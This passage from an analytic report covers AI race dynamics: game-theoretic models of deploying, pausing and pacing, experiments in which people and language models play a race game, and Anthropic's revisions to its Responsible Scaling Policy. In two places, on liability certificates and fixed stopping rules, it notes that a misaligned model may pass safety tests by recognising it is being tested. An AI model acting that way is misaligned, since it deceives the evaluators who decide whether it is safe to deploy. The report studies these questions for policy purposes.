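Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.45. If D is 10, the premium is 0.5, and the firm deploys at a value of 1 instead of 2. If D is 100, the premium is 5, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the firm would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. The firms that worry most about catastrophe then have the most reason to hurry. Each firm can believe that catastrophe is less likely if it goes first, but at most one can be right.

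The same formula implies more caution for a company that finds evidence of misalignment in its own model. Suppose both systems seemed safe with probability 0.5 and D is 100. If a warning sign lowers p₁ to 0.4 and leaves p₂ unchanged, the company should deploy only when V is above 27.5, compared with 2 before. The expected losses from disaster no longer cancel, because following is now safer than leading. However, if both firms train their models in similar ways, the sign may be equally strong evidence that the rival's model is misaligned. If p₂ also falls to 0.4, the threshold for V is only 2.5.

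### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader pay an extra amount, M, if its system turns out to be misaligned. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel, and if the leader takes everything, firms deploy at

(I + (1 − p)M) / p.

A planner who counted both firms' losses would deploy only above (I + 2(1 − p)D) / p. A firm's own level equals the planner's when the liability M is 2D. In the example with D at 10, a liability of 20 raises the firm's level from 2 to 22, and even a liability of 5 raises it to 7.

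Tan accepts that no firm could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, a more extreme form of the limited-liability problem, and that nobody would be left to collect after an extinction. The firm would therefore deposit the money beforehand and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Because that loss would be certain, the firm in the example would need to deposit only 10, which has the same expected cost as a 50 percent chance of losing 20. But the rule depends on the certificate being reliable, and a misaligned model may pass safety tests if it can detect that it is being tested.

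The other remedy is to share the prize. Under a *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. In the example, sharing has little effect until the split is nearly equal:

| Share of the prize that goes to the follower | Value at which firms deploy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 45.5% | 22 |
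| 50% | Never |

A planner would want 22 if D is 10, so the follower should get 45.5 percent. If D is 100, the follower should get 49.5 percent. With an equal split, each firm would rather let the other go first and avoid the cost of deployment. Rivals would also have to believe that the winner would keep its promise, which is hard if winning gives the winner power over everyone else.

### Does the disaster really cancel?

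Tan compares leading with following at the same moment. In that comparison, somebody deploys a system with the same chance of causing a disaster either way, so waiting can't make anyone safer. In reality, if one firm waits, its rival may wait too.

The following test is this report's own calculation, not Tan's. Suppose the rival deploys with probability q if the firm waits, and otherwise nobody deploys and both firms get 0. Let p be 0.5, V be 20, I be 1, D be 100 and S be 0. Deploying has an expected value of

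(0.5 × 20) − (0.5 × 100) − 1 = −41,

and waiting has one of −50q. Deploying is therefore better only if q is above 0.82.

The size of the disaster, D, cancels out completely only if the firm is certain that its rival will go ahead. Otherwise, the larger D is, the closer to certain the firm needs to be before it deploys. If D is 50, q has to be above 0.64, and if D is 1,000, q has to be above 0.98.

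A firm in a crowded field could reasonably be that confident. If three rivals decide independently and each has a 44 percent chance of deploying, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one will. The risk also grows the longer the firm waits. A rival with a 10 percent chance of deploying each month has a 47 percent chance of deploying within six months and an 83 percent chance within 17. Fear of a rival is therefore a better argument against abandoning a model than against pausing it for a few months.

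Even if the rival is certain to deploy, the firm may do better not to deploy first, for two reasons. One is that the rival's system may become safer before the rival deploys it. Tan assumes that p rises with time spent on safety research but holds it fixed when comparing leading with following. Suppose research halves the remaining risk every six months for both the firm and the rival. After about 1.7 months, the chance that the rival's system causes a disaster will have fallen from 50 to 41 percent, and following will be worth −41, the same as deploying now. If the rival will deploy later than that, the firm does better to let it lead.

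The other reason is that the race may not end when the first firm deploys, as Tan assumes it does. Suppose the rival would deploy its own system anyway, and each system has an independent 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that both are safe is 25 percent, so even if the firm could still keep the whole prize, deploying first would be worth

(0.25 × 20) − (0.75 × 100) − 1 = −71.

Staying out is worth −50. The firm should stay out even though its rival is certain to deploy, because its own system would add a second danger without removing the first. If both systems would be safe or unsafe for the same reasons, the firm's system adds no further danger, and deploying is worth −41 again.

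Tan also concedes that a firm could go back to the NPV rule, with the expected loss from a disaster included, if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time. But if monitoring showed that the rival was nearly ready, a firm that was behind might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

Firms may still race when waiting would make everyone safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which three labs choose how much computing power to put into capability research. At the speed they choose, a further month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. If each lab cared only about getting its reward sooner and about its own share of the danger, it would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075. In the model, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for the difference. Gan set the strength of that contest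 to produce the assumed speed, so the figures show how strong the motive would have to be but are not evidence that real labs have it.

### What a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, article 2016) presents an earlier model that does not include timing. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team starts with some level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which slows it down by the same amount. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

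The model also includes *enmity*, e, which measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself. At 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ. If a safe victory of its own is worth 1 to the second team, letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will therefore try to overtake if

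s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without provoking this, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. A longer lead or lower enmity therefore lets it be more careful. With a lead of 0.1, the limit is 0.1 if enmity is 1, and 0.5 if enmity is 0.2.

A larger disaster makes the leader safer in this model, contrary to Tan's result. With a prize of 20, enmity is 0.67 if a disaster costs each team 10 and 0.17 if it costs each team 100. For the same lead of 0.1, the leader's safety rises from 0.15 to 0.6. The results differ because the second team can overtake the leader only by being less safe, which raises the chance of disaster, so the cost of a disaster doesn't cancel out.

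Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other, which is a reason to be cautious about monitoring.

### Should a careful company stay in front?

Some developers argue that a careful company should race because its rivals are less careful. Tan writes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that his company must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Tan finds similar reasoning in statements by Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

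The argument for staying is serious. If others will build dangerous AI whatever one company does, a careful company that leaves will not remove the danger. If it stays, it can study the strongest models, earn money for safety research, and show governments and customers that precautions are practical. It may also gain time, since a company six months ahead can spend three months investigating a warning sign and still be first.

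Suppose a careful company's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 percent chance. If the company leaves, the rival wins and the risk is 30 percent. If it stays and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 20 percent. But if competition leads both to cut back on safety, and each system's risk rises by half, to 15 and 45 percent, the overall risk returns to 30 percent.

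A company's decision to race may change how its rivals behave. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so they reject the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. They also think that advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning. In a laboratory game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. AI companies may not behave like people playing an idealised game, but the result suggests that a careful company might make its rivals more reckless by pulling ahead.

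The argument holds for a company only if its lead is longer than the pauses it expects to take and it is really willing to use that lead. The company can partly check both conditions. A two-month lead is too short if the company needs three months to run its tests. A lead is also worth more if rivals can't jump past the leader. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues) shows that even a tiny head start can sometimes keep rivals out of a patent race, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. New training methods could make leapfrogging possible in AI.

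If rivals can copy a new model within weeks, by reading published research, hiring away staff or stealing the model, the company will never have much of a lead. Its progress will also bring less careful developers closer to dangerous capabilities, so slowing down would slow them too. The argument for staying in front is strongest when rivals make most of their progress independently.

The company also needs evidence that its rivals are less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey supports the general worry, but the decision depends on the few developers close enough to take the lead. The company could compare their accident records, the computing power they give to safety research, and their results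 when outside assessors run the same tests on every model. Its impression of its rivals is weak evidence because it knows much more about its own precautions than about theirs.

The same paper says a key issue is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. If not, rivals would still deploy their own systems later, and being first would do little to protect anyone from them.

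Even if all these facts favour staying ahead, they don't settle what to do with a suspect model. The company can hold that model back and stay close to the frontier, and its lead makes nobody safer if it never uses it to do this. Evidence of misalignment also weakens the case that the company is the safer developer. In the example, if a warning sign raises the danger of its own system from 10 to 30 percent, the danger is the same whichever company wins.

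## When would rivals stop together?

A company that holds back a suspect model would like its rivals to do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, rivals may stop without any agreement, provided each can see what the other is doing.

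### Why two firms might stop without an agreement

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm that stops can't start again, and its rival sees immediately that it has stopped. A disaster would end both firms' profits. As in the one-firm version, the hazard ends when development stops, which here requires both firms to stop.

In the earlier example, a firm without a rival had profit growing at a rate of 0.3 and a hazard that started at 0.2 and rose at a rate of 0.4, so it stopped at about 1. With a rival, a firm that advances also takes customers away from the other firm. Fudenberg and Koh give this effect a rivalry weight of 1, half of which counts when the firms are level, so profit grows at 0.8 in all. The hazard reaches that rate when technology is at

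ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.4 = 3.5.

Neither firm will go beyond this ceiling, and working backwards shows why:

1. Suppose one firm has already stopped when the other reaches 3.5. The remaining firm's profit would grow at a rate of 0.8 at most if it went on, and the hazard is about to exceed that. It stops.
2. Suppose both firms are still going at 3.5. Each knows that if it stops, its rival will be in the position just described and will stop too. Going on would not pay even if the rival stood still, so each firm stops.

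There is also a floor. Fudenberg and Koh call it a monopolist's stopping point, although the firm in question does have a rival, which stopped at the very beginning. As the firm pulls away, it has fewer customers left to win, so it stops when

0.3 + 1/(eᵗ + 1) = 0.2e^(0.4t),

which is at about 1.9. The last firm to stop in a real race faces a rival at least as advanced as this one, so it has at least as much to gain from each step and will go at least as far. The two firms can't both stop earlier either, because each would do better by going on a little after the other had stopped for good.

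The next table shows what happens if both firms stop at the same point. The last column gives each firm's expected value as a multiple of its starting profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas with their discount rate of 0.1.

| Point at which both firms stop | Chance of disaster | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| 1.0 | 22% | 10.5 |
| 1.9 (floor) | 44% | 10.1 |
| 3.5 (ceiling) | 78% | 7.3 |

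Together, the two firms would do best to stop at 1.0, where a firm without a rival would stop, because winning customers from each other adds nothing to their combined profit. But in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these figures, both continue to the ceiling. (An *equilibrium* is a set of plans in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own.) Watching each other keeps the firms from racing for ever, but they still end up worse off than if they had never started.

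This race ends sooner when the technology is more dangerous. If the hazard started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling would be 1.7, and the chance of disaster at the ceiling would be 63 percent instead of 78 percent.

### Slow news and distrust

A firm has less reason to stop if its rival will take a long time to find out. Fudenberg and Koh use another example to show this. Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 as its rival's does. The hazard is 1 a year while either firm keeps going, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. As a multiple of its current yearly profit, a firm expects:

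- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race until the disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

If news of a stop takes more than 15 years to arrive on average, endless racing is an equilibrium. With an average delay of 15 years, the rival has only a 6 percent chance of hearing about the stop before disaster strikes, but stopping first is still worth as much as continuing to race, because a joint stop is worth so much more than racing.

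When news travels much faster than this, the race always ends, but each firm would rather the other stop first, so both may go past the ceiling for a while. The average overshoot is small if the delay is short.

Distrust is a harder problem. Suppose each firm fears that its rival is of a type that will never stop, whatever it sees. With the same figures and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

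- Below 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, two willing firms may stop together at once or race for ever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 17 percent, endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows. If each firm gives the other an even chance of being willing, two willing firms race for ever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because racing in this example is very likely to end in disaster. Firms that see less danger need more trust to stop together. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the same formulas would give a single threshold of 38 percent, below which every equilibrium ends in disaster.

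Faster news can even make a joint stop harder. If two firms expect each other to stop on the same day, either could keep going until it confirmed that the other had stopped, and quick news makes that wait short. If both firms wait, neither stops. When each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, they can stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years on average. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can only race. If it takes less than seven months, it is worthwhile for one firm to stop first and rely on the news reaching the other in time. An inspection scheme that shortens the delay only slightly could therefore do harm where trust is low.

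### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

A developer that pauses can usually resume. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm choose any speed from zero to a maximum of 1, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady speed. There is a hazard only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and the hazard doesn't fall as the firm gets further ahead of safety. After a pause, the hazard lasts until safety research catches up, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* stopping removed it at once.

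*Pacing* means advancing exactly as fast as safety research, which avoids the danger altogether, while *racing* means advancing at full speed. The hazard of a race can change as the firms get further ahead of safety research, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

In their example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 as its own technology advances and shrinks at a rate of 1 as its rival's does. Safety advances at a speed of 1/2. The cost of slowing from 1 to 1/2 depends on what the rival does:

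- If both firms slow down, each loses half of its own effect on profit but also escapes half of its rival's. Growth in profit falls by ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5.
- If one firm slows down alone, it loses ½ × 2 = 1.

Those two numbers are the cutoffs for the effective hazard.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Yes | Yes |
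| Above 1 | No | Yes |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level at the safety limit would each get 0.4 times their starting profit by pacing together forever and 0.3448 times by racing. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and slows to the safe speed until its rival draws level. If the rival then paces too, the leader gets 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race again and gets 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start.

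In the equilibrium with pacing, the firm behind always races until it catches up, and the leader lets it. The leader therefore has to give up its lead before it finds out whether its rival will cooperate. A company that wants to pace with its rivals should not treat their catching up as proof that they have refused to pace. But if the firms are already far beyond what safety research can handle, they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so they race.

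Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one starts racing. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together.

Faster safety research favours pacing because a firm gives up less speed to stay safe. If the hazard were constant at 0.9 and safety advanced at 3/4 instead of 1/2, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the distance beyond safety, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close the pace of safety research comes to full speed.

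Both papers assume that the firms agree about the danger, but real developers may not. If one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the second would rather race even if it were sure the first would pace. Evidence that raises the second firm's estimate above 0.5 makes pacing possible, so a developer that finds evidence of misalignment has a selfish reason to show it to its rivals, at least if the evidence bears on their models too.

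### Why hidden models make pacing harder

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company can advance without its rivals knowing. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their analysis as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. They assume that rivals see only deployed models, and that only deployed models earn profits or create danger.

A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead for the whole lag before its rival reacts. The rival may then race too, but it will never catch up because both firms will be moving at full speed. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. If the lag is longer, cheating earns more than pacing, so pacing collapses. A firm that cheated for 0.61 units would build a lead of 0.3 and earn 36 percent more than in a level race, for as long as the race lasted. Pacing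 survives any lag if the effective hazard is above 1, and fails however short the lag is if the effective hazard is below 0.5.

This gives companies a reason to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside the company could shorten the lag. They may understate the problem, because they assume an unreleased model is harmless. If such a model is dangerous, as in Gan's scenario, a secret lead would put the rival at risk before the rival could respond.

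### Why Tan reached the opposite conclusion

Tan found that firms would deploy at the same point no matter how bad a disaster would be. But in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, firms are more restrained when the danger is greater or the loss is larger. By the same reasoning, if a disaster in the market-share example cost each firm its future profits plus an equal amount, the ceiling would fall from 3.5 to 1.7, and the chance of disaster at the ceiling would fall from 78 to 39 percent.

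The results differ partly because in Tan's model rivals don't respond when a firm holds back, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops at the ceiling causes its rival to stop too. In one example from the previous section, a firm should deploy first only if its rival was more than 82 percent likely to go ahead anyway. That probability could range from near one to near zero, falling as news travels faster and the firms trust each other more.

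*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, resembles Tan's model in this respect. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it adds market structure to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which each developer chooses its level of safety once and for all. A developer in such a model can't reward a rival's restraint because it never sees that restraint.

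The other reason is that Tan's firms can't reduce the danger by holding back, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's can. In *Racing to Ruin*, a joint stop removes the danger completely, which is also an extreme assumption. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after both firms have stopped, like the state hazard described earlier. In the market-share example, a lasting danger would remove the ceiling, because by the rule for state hazard the added danger would never count for more than 0.4, while profit would still be growing at 0.8 when the firms were level. Firms that already face a high risk of ruin also have less future profit to protect, so a higher level of danger would prolong the race.

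For AI, the answer to both questions depends on what a company is stopping. Rivals can easily see that a company has not released a model, but they can't easily see that it has stopped training, the kind of stop that matters in *Racing to Ruin*. Withholding a model also reduces the danger if the danger comes from wide use. If it comes from training, Tan's pessimism is closer to the truth unless someone can inspect data centres and report what they find.

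### Would governments agree to a moratorium?

Governments could also stop the race by banning or suspending the most advanced work. Critics often object that each country would have reason to continue if the other stopped. The race would then be a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Others describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather pause if it could be sure the other would too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, covers both possibilities in one model, which includes the returns countries earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timing.

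Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a moratorium to serve a country's own interests. In their model, two countries each choose once between pausing and racing. Racing makes a country more likely to win but gives its system a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 in the main case, and each country loses C if there is a catastrophe.

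The table shows the results of their formulas when capability matters a great deal and luck only a little. The first column gives the leading country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Leader's chance of winning | Both race | Both may race or both may pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | C above 4.3 |

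If the countries are level and a catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good, they are in a trust dilemma, where each should pause if it expects the other to pause and otherwise race. They need a way to verify the pause more than they need persuading of the danger. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing would also help. If the loser still received 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the two limits in the first row would fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

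When the leader is far enough ahead to have a 95 percent chance of winning, it should pause whatever its rival does. The country behind should still race if C is below 3.9, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

The model probably makes pausing look better than it is, because a country that "pauses" can still win, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe. A real moratorium would also delay the benefits, and the research done during it might not remove all the danger.

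Roussel and colleagues think that racing still dominates, but that governments are moving towards the range where a pause makes sense, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious risk. They cite open letters, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the creation of national AI safety institutes, and opinion polls. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government puts C above 1.6. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

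### How people and language models play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people behaved in a simple race. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and put them in pairs, and 340 completed the task. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

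A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent if they had chosen it in every round. If both players always chose Unsafe, each would expect a payoff of about 61, 27 or 7 respectively, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, the players would therefore do slightly better if both always chose Unsafe.

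Neither of the main predictions that the experimenters had registered in advance held up. People chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent, and their attitude to risk in a separate task didn't predict their choices. They did choose Unsafe more often at 10 percent, a condition the experimenters added later. (A figure caption says the opposite, but its test statistics and the signs in the main regressions point this way.)

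Players had good reason to choose Unsafe sometimes, even at the highest level. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would have won the whole prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

The clearest pattern, which came from unplanned analyses, was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that one company's recklessness spreads to its rivals, and that visible restraint might spread too. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were no more cautious when they were ahead.

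Companies may increasingly rely on AI systems for advice about such decisions. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race and collected 60 player histories for each model. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
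| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. Most of the models also varied less in how they played than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the histories into eleven patterns of play and found all eleven among the people, but three cautious patterns accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's histories.

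The models may not have understood the game well enough for these figures to reveal a strategy. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when they described the same game with a different story or different labels. They did not run this test on the seven models in the comparison, and they describe their findings as exploratory.

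Instructions about a character's attitude to risk could also reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano normally chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). When the instructions described a company executive who was very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

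Neither experiment tests whether a shared danger would make rivals stop together. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, and the loser kept its earnings however recklessly the winner had played. A player's only reason to fear an opponent's Unsafe choices was therefore the risk of losing the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, each firm restrains itself because its rival's restraint protects it too, but a rival's restraint gave the players in these races no such protection.

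## What have AI companies done when they faced this choice?

The players in those races could change their minds in every round. A company can instead announce in advance what evidence would make it stop. It then loses some of the flexibility that makes an option valuable, but its managers will find it harder to change the criteria later, and its rivals may trust it more.

### Should a company fix its stopping conditions in advance?

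Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, point out that a research project often differs from a share option in three ways. The team's own work changes the project's prospects, whereas the holder of a share option can't change what the share is worth. The project also has no market price and no expiry date.

Such a project is hard to abandon because nobody can prove that it has failed. A team that misses a technical target has shown only that it couldn't reach the target with the time and money it had. It can ask for more of both, try another method, or look for different customers. At one technology firm, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally recognised should end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

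People inside a company also have different reasons to stop a project. An executive with twenty projects can lose one without much harm, but the manager of that project may lose a career. Adner and Levinthal call this the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". They recommend setting the project's aims, milestones and deadline at the start, and accept that the company will sometimes waste a useful discovery as a result. They argue from logic and earlier research on escalation, and offer no new data on how often projects end on schedule.

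The example of the possibly misaligned model shows what is at stake. At a 25 percent probability of misalignment, pausing to run the 90 percent test had an expected value of 8, provided the company abandoned a model that failed. Suppose there is instead a chance k that it will explain the failure away and continue. The model fails 30 percent of the time, and continuing after a failure has an expected value of −70, so the pause is worth

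8 − (0.3 × 70 × k) = 8 − 21k.

If k is above 38 percent, the company should abandon the model at once, because it can't rely on itself to act on the result.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that rigid stopping conditions take too little account of learning. They compare a project to a voyage up an uncharted river in search of gold. The captain can set a rough time limit before leaving but has to choose the course on the way. They also list ways to end a bad project, such as separating the people who start projects from those who evaluate them, publicly stating a spending limit, and letting outsiders apply pressure.

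Another reply, *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), argues that escalation is mainly a problem in organizations other than unregulated for-profit companies. Guenzel's evidence on takeovers suggests that those companies escalate too. In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal answered that their critics had treated a strategic tradeoff as a simple implementation problem.

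The size of that tradeoff depends on the possible loss. In the example, a company that can reconsider a failed test gains at most 0.075 × 20 = 1.5, by rescuing every sound model that failed. The probability that a model is misaligned and fails is 0.225, and excusing such a model loses 100. Reconsidering is therefore worthwhile only if the company would excuse fewer than one in 15 of the misaligned models that fail. If the loss were only 20, the limit would be one in three. A fixed rule makes more sense for dangerous models than for ordinary research, although a misaligned model that recognises the test can still pass it.

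A public rule can also affect rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms stop together only if each thinks the other is likely enough to be willing to stop. A promise to stop makes a firm's willingness more believable, as long as the firm would lose a lot by breaking it.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published such a rule in September 2023 in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic needed before its models reached them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

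*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the pledge originally allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, extended the exception to any case in which a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

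Anthropic also revised its conditions. In 2024 it decided that a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own would trigger further evaluation rather than automatically requiring stricter safeguards. It said it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered needed those safeguards. McGrath and colleagues might call this learning, while Adner and Levinthal might call it the drift that fixed criteria are meant to prevent. Outsiders can't easily tell which it was, because Anthropic both judged the change and benefited from it.

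The policy changed how companies acted. Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic removed the pause pledge in Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. This is another form of Adner and Levinthal's problem, since no test could prove that a model had crossed a threshold.

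Anthropic applied its safeguards in these uncertain cases. But it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. It also thought that a single company might not be able to meet the strictest security standards on its own, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on an argument about competition. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument has the same gaps as the general case for staying ahead.

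Williams and Freund add a reason that applies to any fixed rule. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Under a fixed rule, people may argue about whether the condition has been met instead of whether to stop.

Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
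|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match their level of risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to copy | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

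This leaves out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which careless rivals are close behind. The promises to delay also apply only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic can continue if it is unsure where they stand. If two developers with weak safeguards both adopted the promise in the second row, neither would have to delay.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make commitments if Anthropic can't. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he never expected such policies to be ironclad. He hoped they would make companies work urgently on safeguards because falling short would be embarrassing. Commenters on his post disagree about whether the original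 idea implied that a company would pause alone.

The embarrassment of breaking a pledge to stop would change a company's decision only when the decision is close. In the committee example, the company should continue after a failed test if it would lose more than 70 by stopping. If it would also lose 5 by breaking a pledge, that threshold would rise to 75. If competitive pressure raised the loss from stopping above 75, the company would still break the pledge.

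Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report in which the company admits a high risk but justifies releasing the model anyway would get less attention. They came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. But it still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

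### What the companies stopped in 2026

Within six months of version 3.0, both OpenAI and Anthropic had halted some of their work. The next table lists the main decisions of 2026.

| Company and month | What it stopped | For how long |
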